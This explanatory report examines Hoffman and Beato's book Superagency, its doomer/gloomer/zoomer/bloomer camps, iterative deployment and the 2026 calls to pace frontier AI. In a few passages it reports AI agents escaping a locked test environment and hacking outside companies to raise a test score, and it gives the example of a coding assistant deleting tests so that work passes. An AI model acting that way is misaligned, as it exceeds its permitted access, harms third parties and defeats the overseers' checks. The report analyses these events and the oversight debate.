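# Superagency and the case for broad public access to AI as a safety strategy

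## The book, its authors and the words it uses

Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato's *Superagency* (2025), subtitled *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, is about how a society should bring artificial intelligence (AI) into general use. Hoffman and Beato argue that AI becomes more useful and safer when very many people use it early and developers correct it as they learn from that use. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, calls this method iterative deployment. It conflicts with the view that developers should hold AI back until they have proved it safe, and with the idea that experts and regulators can design the technology's future in advance.

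Authors Equity, a New York publisher, brought the book out on January 28, 2025. It runs to 259 pages in eleven chapters, and several chapter titles state arguments, including "Innovation is Safety", "Law Is Code" and "The Triumph of the Private Commons". The book uses "private commons" to mean privately owned services that work as shared public resources. It entered The New York Times' *Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) at number nine, according to the copy that the City of Lubbock, Texas, circulated for its library. That ranking reflects sales for the week ending February 1, which included the book's first five days on sale. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews, in *Superagency*, was less enthusiastic and called its ideas "industry-friendly".

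Hoffman and Beato set out to answer the question in their subtitle. In an interview with the business news programme Marketplace, *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), Hoffman complained that most talk about AI starts from fear of what could go wrong, and said that nobody reaches a good future merely by forbidding bad ones. The introduction, which he and Beato also published separately as *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, opens with earlier fears about new technology. Fifteenth-century critics thought the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation. Critics of the early car blamed it for divorce. In 1961 labour experts told *Time* magazine that automation would increase the number of "permanently unemployed", yet US unemployment was lower when Hoffman and Beato wrote than it had been that year.

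Their history is brief, as Hoffman acknowledges. He told Marketplace that he had asked AI programs to criticise his draft as a historian of technology would, and that most of them found his account of the steam engine too simple. He replied that a historian would need hundreds of pages where he had four. The printing press is a harder case. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation held two days after publication, Hoffman said that nearly a century of religious war followed the press, so by his own account the fifteenth-century critics were partly right. He disputes that the disorder was a reason to do without printing, and he wants people to manage the transition to AI better than they managed the transition to printing.

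### Hoffman, Beato and their interests

Reid Hoffman is an entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn and sat on PayPal's founding board. He sets out his interests in AI in the book's introduction. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn. He donated to OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, led the first round of investment in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from 2019 to early 2023. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, the maker of the conversational assistant Pi, with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. He has also invested in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock.

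GeekWire (2026), a technology news site, reported that Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments at Greylock and his role at Inflection. In March 2024 Microsoft, where Hoffman was a director, hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and signed a licensing deal with the company reportedly worth $650 million. Hoffman mentions neither this deal nor Manas AI in the introduction. Manas AI uses AI to look for cancer drugs, and he launched it the day before the book came out, as Knowledge at Wharton noted in *Embracing AI*.

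He is now giving up the most prominent of these posts, his seat on Microsoft's board. Microsoft reported in a *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, that Hoffman had decided on June 2, 2026 not to stand again, and that the decision did not stem from any disagreement with management. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) cites the company's October proxy statement as confirming his departure. Hoffman remains a director until the annual meeting, scheduled for December 8, 2026 according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page. He has said that he wants to concentrate on Manas. The biographical note to Hoffman's *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, a reprint of the introduction from February 2025, described him as a partner at Greylock and a co-founder of Inflection, but mentioned no current office at Inflection.

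Hoffman acknowledges that readers may take his optimism for hype that serves his investments. He replies that he invested because he had watched the technology improve at close range and come to believe in its benefits. He adds that wanting AI to succeed gives him a reason to look out for its dangers. His answer settles little about his judgment, since a person can hold a sincere belief and a financial stake in it at once. His claims about safety, though, can be checked independently of his motives.

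Greg Beato has written about technology and culture since the early days of the Web, for *Wired*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the libertarian magazine *Reason* and many others. On Andrew Keen's podcast Keen On America, he acknowledged a tension between Hoffman's entrepreneurial optimism and his own more measured outlook, which was clearest when the conversation turned to whether the big technology companies deserve trust. The "I" in the introduction is Hoffman, who also gave most of the public talks, so the public generally hears the more confident version of the argument.

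### Agency, superagency and the compass

Hoffman and Beato use "agency" to mean a person's ability to make choices and influence their own life. They think people fear losing it each time a major technology arrives, whether the worry is about jobs, privacy or misinformation. The word does not refer here to "AI agents", the industry's term for software that carries out tasks on its own. Beato had to explain the difference on Keen's podcast because the title is easy to misread.

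Superagency is what happens when many people gain a new technological power at about the same time, so that each benefits from the others' use as well as their own. Hoffman's standard example is the car. A person who buys one can travel farther, which is ordinary agency. Once doctors have cars too, they can make house calls to a sick child or grandparent who cannot be moved, and the patient benefits without owning a car or knowing how to drive.

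Under this definition, superagency requires many people to use a technology. Arango (2025), in a summary also titled *Superagency*, quotes the book on a "critical mass of individuals" whose new abilities compound through society. A technology that stayed with a few laboratories could not produce superagency however powerful it became, so Hoffman and Beato have a reason to favour wide access apart from safety. The definition also covers only gains. The patient who owns no car is sometimes a pedestrian, and other people's cars can hit pedestrians. When millions of people take up a tool, harms can compound along with the gains, and the definition does not settle whether the gains are larger.

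The AI counterpart of the doctor's car is expertise on demand. Hoffman said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that would be better than the average general practitioner of the day and cost under $5 an hour to run. He described to Marketplace a tutor for every subject and every age. These were forecasts by an investor in the field, though he presented the medical assistant as needing no further invention.

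Hoffman and Beato propose steering towards such a future with what they call a techno-humanist compass. They contrast it with a blueprint, in which the result is fixed in advance and any departure counts as an error. A compass gives only a direction, and its user expects to change route when conditions differ from what they supposed. The direction here is technology that broadly enlarges people's agency, individually and together, which is why they call the compass "humanist". They offer the image partly as a reply to the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt. They grant that new technologies exert a pull of their own, but maintain that people can still steer.

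Hoffman and Beato argue that people keep their agency only by helping to shape AI, and so must move as fast as it does. This is a surprising conclusion, since a humanist might be expected to want AI slowed down if it could one day replace people entirely. Their first requirement is that billions of people get equitable, hands-on access to AI and experiment with it as they choose. Their techno-humanist compass is much less help in deciding when to stop than in choosing a direction. Hoffman says that new evidence can justify a change of pace, direction or even strategy, but he gives no example of such evidence in the introduction. Readers have to look elsewhere in the authors' statements to learn when they would hold a system back.

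### Terms for releasing AI

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to the public, learning from how people use them, and making changes before and after the next release. For example, if users find that a chatbot gives wrong doses for a common medicine, its developer fixes the fault and tests the next system for it. Hoffman and Beato take the term from OpenAI and favour the method because it leaves room to change plans.

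The method requires users, and there are several ways to provide them. Broad access is hands-on use of AI by the general public, usually through a company's service, as when a parent asks an app about a sick child. The company keeps the model on its own computers, so it can alter or withdraw the system. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and alter the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so a hobbyist with one on a laptop can keep using it even if the developer regrets the release.

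Hoffman strongly supports open-source software but is wary of open weights. He sat on the board of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, for eleven years, and described himself to the Council on Foreign Relations as a champion of open-source software, where anyone can read the code and help make it safer. He argued that open weights lack this advantage because people can use the model but learn little by inspecting it, and that some could modify it to give advice on making and delivering anthrax. His call for billions of people to have access to AI therefore does not extend to letting everyone download every model.

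Restricted release is narrower still. A developer gives a model, or some of its abilities, only to selected users. For example, a company might let only vetted security firms use a tool for finding software flaws. In pre-release testing, a developer or outside evaluators test a model before the public can use it. One common form is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, for instance by trying to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon. Hoffman supports pre-release testing. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI for asking the developers of the largest models to run such tests and be ready to show the government their results. President Trump repealed the order on his first day in office. Iterative deployment as Hoffman describes it therefore includes testing before release, and he and his critics disagree about how much such testing can find and who should decide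 that it is enough.

The stakes are highest for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning Hoffman singled out in January 2025, was a frontier model then but is not now. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. A small example is a programming assistant that is told to make software pass its tests and deletes the tests. Hoffman and Beato acknowledge in the introduction that many researchers expect AI to become able to act on its own in ways that conflict with human intentions.

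### Three claims

*Superagency* makes three separate claims. The first is that AI will benefit people, through medical assistants, tutors and faster research. The second is that wide use will make AI safer. Arango quotes Hoffman and Beato's description of the "bloomers", the camp they sympathize with most among the four into which they sort opinion on AI. Bloomers believe that the fastest and most effective way to develop safer and fairer tools is to open them to users with different values and intentions. The third claim is that halting AI is not feasible. Hoffman and Beato argue that groups compete, and that a ban is hard to agree on within one group, harder within a nation and harder still worldwide, especially when the technology is powerful. They conclude that people will create whatever technology they can.

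The introduction combines the three claims in one sentence, where the authors advise steering towards a better future that makes worse ones harder to reach. But any one of the claims could be true while another was false. A drug can help millions of patients even though selling it to millions may be a poor way to discover its side effects. Likewise, even if no one can stop AI worldwide, a company can still delay a model, or offer it to a thousand users before offering it to a hundred million.

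Hoffman's remarks on pandemics support the claim that AI makes the world safer, which is easily confused with the claim that mass use makes AI safer. He argued to Marketplace that only AI could detect a very dangerous new disease and produce vaccines fast enough, and that holding AI back would therefore raise one risk of catastrophe in order to lower another. If he is right, AI would provide the same benefit even if only a few public health laboratories had it. His argument gives no reason to think that mass use uncovers or fixes AI's faults.

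The rest of this report examines the second claim. The third matters here because it determines what wide use should be compared with. If governments and companies could stop or greatly slow the development of AI, the defenders of mass use would have to show that it is safer than waiting. If not, they would have less to prove, because the alternative would be AI developed by a few companies or rival states with little public contact. Hoffman and Beato mostly write as though development cannot be stopped or greatly slowed. But Hoffman has allowed for something in between. He has said that American controls on exports of advanced chips to China slow a rival down without stopping it, and he wants firm, narrow measures to keep the most dangerous uses of AI from terrorists and hostile states.

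## The four camps: doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

According to Arango's summary of *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato sort opinion on AI into four camps. Doomers believe that, in the worst case, misaligned superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) might destroy humanity. Gloomers believe that this fear distracts from nearer harms such as job losses, disinformation and systemic bias. Zoomers expect the gains from AI to far exceed its risks. Bloomers, including Hoffman, think AI can advance human progress if people develop and release it with care.

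The camps also disagree about policy. Doomers want to stop AI. Gloomers want strict regulation but would not reject the technology, according to *Doomers, Bloomers, and Zoomers* (Grindlinger, 2025), an account of Hoffman's conversation with Hillary Clinton at 92NY in New York. Zoomers want rapid expansion and often oppose regulation. Bloomers accept some regulation but want it to be based on what people learn by using AI.

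Suppose a company plans to offer the public a chatbot that gives medical advice. A doomer would worry less about the chatbot than about the more powerful model the company will train next. A gloomer would want a regulator to approve it, and would ask who pays when it misses a tumour. A zoomer would release it at once. A bloomer would also release it early, but would record its mistakes, correct them and expect regulators to base their rules on that record.

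Hoffman sides with the bloomers mainly because of the harm caused by delay. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the suffering between now and the arrival of a cheap medical assistant is "all on us" for not having built it sooner. He also expects early versions of any technology to be poor. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he said that people discover the best form for a technology, and the limits it needs, only over successive versions. This view separates him from the "tech utopian", his term for someone who thinks any new technology is good because it is new. At 92NY he said that demanding zero errors from a large system amounts to trying to stop the future.

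The benefits lost through delay are a good argument for releasing useful products quickly, but a weaker one for building more capable models quickly. If existing models are good enough to run a medical assistant, developers can release the assistant while slowing their work on the next generation of models.

Hoffman wants people from all four camps to use AI because he thinks different perspectives will produce better results, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. A doomer's objections then become useful feedback. But someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence has a reason not to use AI, since paying customers help fund the next model.

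### How the definitions shift

Hoffman described the camps to three audiences in the week the book came out, and his description of the gloomers varied most. At 92NY he described them as sceptics who wanted strict rules. At the Council on Foreign Relations, according to the transcript, he said they think AI is inevitable, because so many companies and countries are working on it, and that it will be bad. In Wharton's paraphrase of his remarks there, they foresaw inevitable job loss and human displacement. Neither of the last two descriptions includes the book's point that gloomers think talk of extinction is a distraction.

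These differences affect who counts as a gloomer. For example, a campaigner might want governments to ban hiring software that discriminates against women, and be impatient with talk of killer robots. She fits the book's and 92NY's definitions but not the Council on Foreign Relations version, because she thinks people can refuse a technology.

The change also affects the argument. If gloomers think AI is inevitable, they already accept Hoffman and Beato's claim that nobody can halt it, and they differ from bloomers only in their forecast, which makes them look like pessimists with nothing to propose. If they want strict regulation, they have a rival proposal, and the dispute is about who should decide how AI enters general use. According to the Kirkus review of *Superagency*, the book objects to gloomers because they favour official oversight, which suggests that the dispute over who decides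 is the important one.

The camp assigned to people who worry about job losses also varies. In his interview with Quartz, Hoffman counted among the doomers people who fear that humans will use AI for harm, whether in war or by destroying jobs. A union official who expects mass unemployment would therefore be a doomer by the Quartz definition but a gloomer by the one given at Wharton. The Quartz interviewer joked that gloomers were "stocking their bunkers just in case", which portrays them as milder doomers.

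Hoffman's description of his own camp, the bloomers, varies. In the Wharton account, bloomers drive forward "while tapping the brakes". At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that "acceleration is good" so long as people are smart about risks. The second version is close to the zoomers' position, and Hoffman said little there about when he would brake, apart from his measures against the most dangerous uses. When the investor and writer Esther Dyson asked him about predatory business models, he said he would not slow AI development while society worked out how to deal with such harms.

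### Four questions on one scale

The definitions of the four camps answer at least four separate questions: how large the danger is, which danger matters most, whether anyone can stop or slow development, and who should decide. The camps therefore don't fall on a single line from fear to enthusiasm, although Grindlinger calls them a spectrum. Hoffman defines doomers mainly by the size of the danger. He defines gloomers in the book by the kind of danger, at the Council on Foreign Relations by whether AI is inevitable, and at 92NY by their wish for regulation. Bloomers are distinguished by their belief that wide use is the best way to make AI safer.

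A person's answer to one question does not determine their answers to the others. Someone can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that no government can stop it. The public statements of five people and groups show how loosely the answers are connected.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, comes closest to the doomers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces the institute's open letter, whose more than 50,000 signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Their position is narrower than the doomer position in Hoffman's talks, since they do not ask to stop all AI and they say what would end the ban.

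Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Hoffman a gloomer's question at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said industrialisation had harmed public health and working conditions and concentrated wealth, and asked which political institutions would ensure that AI benefited everyone. Hoffman replied that wealth was also concentrated before industrialisation, and that products made for billions of people tend to reach rich and poor alike. He suggested that independent auditors oversee AI companies, as they already do with company accounts.

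President Trump is nearer to the zoomers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 and said that "whoever wins AI wins". When Hoffman asked Clinton to place herself on the scale, she chose a spot between bloomer and gloomer. She liked the idea of learning by doing but worried about people who "drive off over the cliff". She also feared that the United States would be outmanoeuvred unless it went "full speed ahead", which is closer to the zoomer view.

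Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fits no camp. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a forecast as hopeful as any of Hoffman's. He also wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

| Camp, person or group | How large is the danger? | Which danger comes first? | Can anyone stop or slow AI? | Who should decide? |
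|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Possibly human extinction | AI that escapes human control | They want to stop it | Not stated |
| Gloomers | Serious | Job losses, disinformation, bias | No, in two of Hoffman's talks | Regulators |
| Zoomers | Small beside the gains | Not stated | They see no reason to | Developers, with little regulation |
| Bloomers | Manageable | A badly handled transition, extreme misuse | Nobody can stop it | Developers and users, with rules based on experience |
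| Future of Life Institute letter | Not stated | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Yes, by prohibition | Scientists and the public |
| Marc Rotenberg | Serious | Concentrated wealth, harm to workers and health | Not stated | Political institutions |
| Donald Trump | Not stated | Losing the race | He refuses to slow it | Not stated |
| Hillary Clinton | Serious enough for guardrails | Falling behind rivals, careless use | Not stated | Society, adjusting rules as it learns |
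| Dario Amodei | Catastrophic if AI outruns its safeguards | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Companies and governments can slow it together | Companies and governments, with outside evaluators checking |

The four-camp scheme favors the bloomers. Doomers, gloomers and zoomers each hold a view that many people would find extreme or incomplete, while the bloomers want both progress and care. Few people would reject that description, and Amodei could accept all of it. Hoffman differs from his critics mainly on how fast AI should develop and who should have authority over it.

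### Who chose the word "doomer"

Some people object that "doomer" is an insult. Hoffman denied this at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying "this is how they call themselves", but he named nobody who does. There is some support for his claim on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses AI risk. The blogger described himself in a post's title as "not as much of a doomer", using the word as an ordinary description that people in the debate can accept or qualify.

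Others do not accept the label. Amodei says critics accuse his company of "doomerism", as well as hype and regulatory capture (an industry bending rules to its own advantage). Hoffman has also used the word as a criticism. Later in the same talk, he called academics doomers if the scale of new AI systems frightened them, and said they did not understand that scale. He did not claim that those academics had chosen the name. Some people in the debate do call themselves doomers, but this does not show that they chose the name first or that it suits everyone Hoffman applies it to.

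### The camps in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people who build frontier models began asking for the means to slow down. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a leading proponent of acceleration who was rattled by the breach. He told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

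A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). The signatories wrote that AI could create a dramatically better future, but warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

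More than 1,100 people had signed the letter on the day it was published, according to *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. That evening, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. His estimates appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is strong evidence of concern among senior researchers, but weaker evidence about ordinary staff, most of whom did not sign.

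The signatories do not belong to one camp, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* remarked that they do not agree with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow a "deadly race" if they are to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed a stop, and assured "accelerationist" followers that the pause would not last forever. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

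Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter, explains that they could sign together because it separates preparing to slow AI from slowing it. A person can support the preparation without having decided that it is time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, called the letter "softpedalling". He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, someone would close it immediately. His complaint came from the doomers' side, and it shows that the letter fell well short of what they want.

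Hoffman and Beato argue that rivalry makes global coordination very difficult, so prohibition alone will not produce a good future. The letter's signatories also see competition as an obstacle, since it keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, but they conclude that governments should start building the means to coordinate.

Amodei went further on September 12. He wanted companies to begin slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also worried by the Hugging Face attack, which had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

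Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that none of this meant halting model training.

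His reasons for rejecting an earlier slowdown are close to the bloomers' thinking. He thought the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he wrote, are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. He agrees with Hoffman that people learn about AI from real systems, but concludes that they now need more time to learn from the ones they have before they build much stronger ones.

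Amodei's rivals welcomed the essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that xAI founder Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to his own plan for an industry body that would test frontier models before release. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. It is also easier to promise to admit evaluators than to promise to slow down while a competitor does not.

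Some observers doubted the motives behind the campaign. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the largest models might not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Alberto noted that some readers saw the essay as marketing. Hoffman's optimism faces the same suspicion.

Governments were less receptive. Trump refused to slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, and Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably would not happen. The governments' reaction supports Hoffman and Beato's view that global coordination is extremely hard. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the industry's fiercest rivals, accepted the same form of outside scrutiny, which weakens any suggestion that rivals can never agree.

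Amodei and most of the letter's signatories would count as bloomers if that only meant hoping for great benefits while taking care about risks. Unlike Hoffman and Beato, however, they ask for collective control over the pace of development, which the book's introduction treats as close to futile. Altman is harder to place, because he led the company whose release method the book adopts, yet he now thinks that development itself may need pacing. An earlier letter, dated September 4 and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), also doesn't fit a single camp. In it, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws feared a catastrophe, as doomers do, but called on the companies to prevent it by coordinating among themselves, whereas Hoffman's gloomers look to regulators.

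The four definitions don't cover how widely a company should share the models it has already built. A developer can train new models slowly and still offer each one to everybody, or train them quickly and keep them private. The two issues came up separately in July 2026, when an open letter defending open models appeared shortly before the one on pacing. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed that Anthropic had not signed the letter on open models. Three days later the company published its own position, warning of misuse and saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

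## The case that mass use makes AI safer

Hoffman and Beato argue that mass use makes AI safer because the makers of complicated products never find all the faults themselves. A drug company tests a new medicine on a few thousand patients and may learn of a rare side effect only after millions have taken it. Hoffman and Beato expect the same of AI, so they want a large and varied public to use each system while its faults still do little damage.

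### From unforeseen uses to safer tools

Nobody can foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose tool. In their introduction, Hoffman and Beato point out that forecasting has failed optimists as well as pessimists. The flying cars of *The Jetsons* never arrived, and neither did the mass unemployment forecast in 1961. A chatbot is harder to predict than most products because its users can type anything into it. The same program drafts a eulogy, explains a blood test and writes a schoolchild's essay, and its developer chose none of those tasks. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that regulators who write rules for imagined cases expect too much of anyone's intelligence, "including my own".

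The introduction takes an example of unplanned use from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates complains that a written text reaches people who have no business with it and cannot answer them when they misread it. Hoffman and Beato reply that writing gave both authors and readers more agency, because readers could learn from, alter and extend the work of people they would never have met. The comparison can be extended to correcting AI after its release. Socrates was right that an author could not correct a scroll once it had left him, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can correct it for every user at once. Open-weight models are closer to the scroll, because the developer cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

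It also matters who the users are. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato write that bloomers believe the "fastest and most effective way" to develop tools that are "safer, more equitable, and more useful" is to open them to "a diverse range of users with different values and intentions" (quoted in Arango's summary).

A varied group of users helps find faults because a developer's own testers tend to share a language, an education and a set of assumptions. A tester in California is unlikely to ask about a cassava crop, or to ask in Hausa, so he will probably miss faults that appear only in those conversations. He may also see a fault and not recognize it. If a chatbot answers every question about frail parents by recommending a care home, he may think the answer sensible, while a user who expects to look after her parents herself will see a prejudice. Users with bad intentions also expose a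 model's weaknesses when they try to trick it into helping with a crime, though some of them will get the help.

For Hoffman and Beato's "fastest" claim to hold, mass use must be faster than the alternatives. A developer could pay a few thousand people on five continents to use a model before its release, which would provide much of the variety of mass use without exposing the public. Mass use would still have the advantage of scale.

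Hoffman and Beato want the public involved early because weak systems tend to make small mistakes. A chatbot that can only talk may give bad advice, but it can't empty a bank account as a system with access to one could. Developers who learn how chatbots flatter people, invent facts or ignore instructions will know what to guard against when later models can act. Hoffman acknowledged to the Council on Foreign Relations that a society which develops AI knows some things will go wrong, "because that's what innovation and risk look like". He compares AI to the car, which went on sale long before it had seatbelts.

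Hoffman relies largely on commercial pressure to make companies fix the faults that users find. In a June 2026 Masters of Scale interview, *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he credited capitalism's success to the way it directs resources to whatever raises quality and lowers price. He also said that in highly paid work such as law or programming, a model 85 per cent as good as the best one is worth almost nothing. On that reasoning, a company whose chatbot invents court cases will soon lose the lawyers who use it to a rival, so it has a reason to fix the faults they report quickly.

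He would add penalties where customers do not punish a harm themselves. His example at the Council on Foreign Relations was footage of terrorist acts on social media. He thinks a regulator should measure how many people saw the footage, require the company's auditors to check the count, and set fines that rise steeply between one viewer and 100,000. The regulator should not prescribe a method, such as a fifteen-minute delay on broadcasts, so the company would invent its own way to avoid the fines.

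Competition can also make products less safe, and commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice and dislike. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max airliner. Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, argues that markets and lawsuits often do a poor job of limiting catastrophic risks that are very unlikely in any given year. A company can profit from such a risk for a long time before the catastrophe, and may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards. Hoffman conceded a similar point in an interview with Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, when he said that the market can broadly choose which products people adopt but that cigarettes and opioids were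 harder cases.

Using AI changes people as well as products. A teacher who has marked many AI-written essays redesigns the homework, and a bank that has encountered a cloned voice stops accepting voices as proof of identity. These adaptations make a model less dangerous even if its developer never changes it. Hoffman told Goldman that the transition to any general-purpose technology is painful, and that the aim is to get through it with as much grace and as little pain as possible. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he predicted that people who use AI may displace many who do not, and proposed using AI to retrain those displaced.

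The last step is the belief that the world could not hold AI back even if it wanted to. Hoffman and Beato compare global coordination to "herding cats" that carry weapons and worship different gods. Goldman suggested to Hoffman that humanity can decide how much pain to accept. Hoffman answered that he had never seen this happen, because people have a right to build and sell products and others have a right to buy them. The argument continued in November 2026. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier models, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak described a ban on training as "an exhaustive surveillance state".

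Homeland Security Newswire cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as an example of coordination on a smaller scale. The conference did much to keep research on the new DNA techniques from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of the dangers. The article considers it a weak precedent for AI because commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves the way scientific rivals may.

### Rare faults and large numbers

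A little arithmetic shows why the public can find faults that careful testers miss. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of all conversations, and suppose the conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the next no more likely. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 1 − p. The chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fault appears at least once is therefore

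1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in 10 million conversations, a developer who runs 100,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In 100 million public conversations, the fault is almost certain to appear, and will do so ten times on average.

| Conversations | Average number of appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
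| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

By the same formula, if testers run 100,000 conversations without seeing a particular fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that it appears less often than about once in 33,000 conversations. At that rate, 100 million public conversations would still contain about 3,000 failures.

A large system probably has many rare faults. If it had a thousand, each as rare as the fault in the table, the testers would find about ten of them and the public would find nearly all. The public would also suffer about 10,000 failures.

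Testers can improve their odds by looking for trouble, as red teams do. For example, a chatbot might give the wrong dose of a medicine only when the user mixes two languages in the question. If one conversation in 10,000 is of that kind, and the fault appears in one in 1,000 of those, it appears in one conversation in 10 million overall. A tester who suspected that mixing languages caused errors and tried 100,000 such conversations would expect to see the fault 100 times. The public's advantage is therefore in finding faults that nobody thought to look for. Hoffman and Beato's case is strong if there are many such faults and weaker if a good red team can anticipate most faults.

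Mass use reveals rare faults by letting them happen. In the example, ten people receive a wrong dose, and the developer does not learn of the fault until one of them notices and complains. If only one affected user in twenty does so, the chance that the developer hears about the fault during 100 million conversations falls from near certainty to about 39%. Raising it to 95% would take about 600 million conversations, in which about 60 people would receive the wrong dose.

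### How OpenAI came to the method

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, before it had a product for the general public. The model could continue a piece of writing in fluent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version with 124 million parameters in February and larger versions in May and August. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

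In February 2023 OpenAI, which had already released ChatGPT, set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is generally smarter than people. It argued that a gradual transition would give the public and governments time to understand what was happening, and that developers learn best from a tight cycle of release and correction. It also wrote that the balance of benefits and dangers might shift as systems became stronger, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous release. In April 2023 it gave the reason that Hoffman and Beato begin with, that no amount of research and testing can predict every good use of a system or every abuse. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, so it was recommending public use in addition to testing.

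OpenAI gave a fuller account in a March 2025 document on its approach to safety and alignment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who expects this can only rehearse for that moment, and will treat its current, weak systems with more caution than they deserve, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

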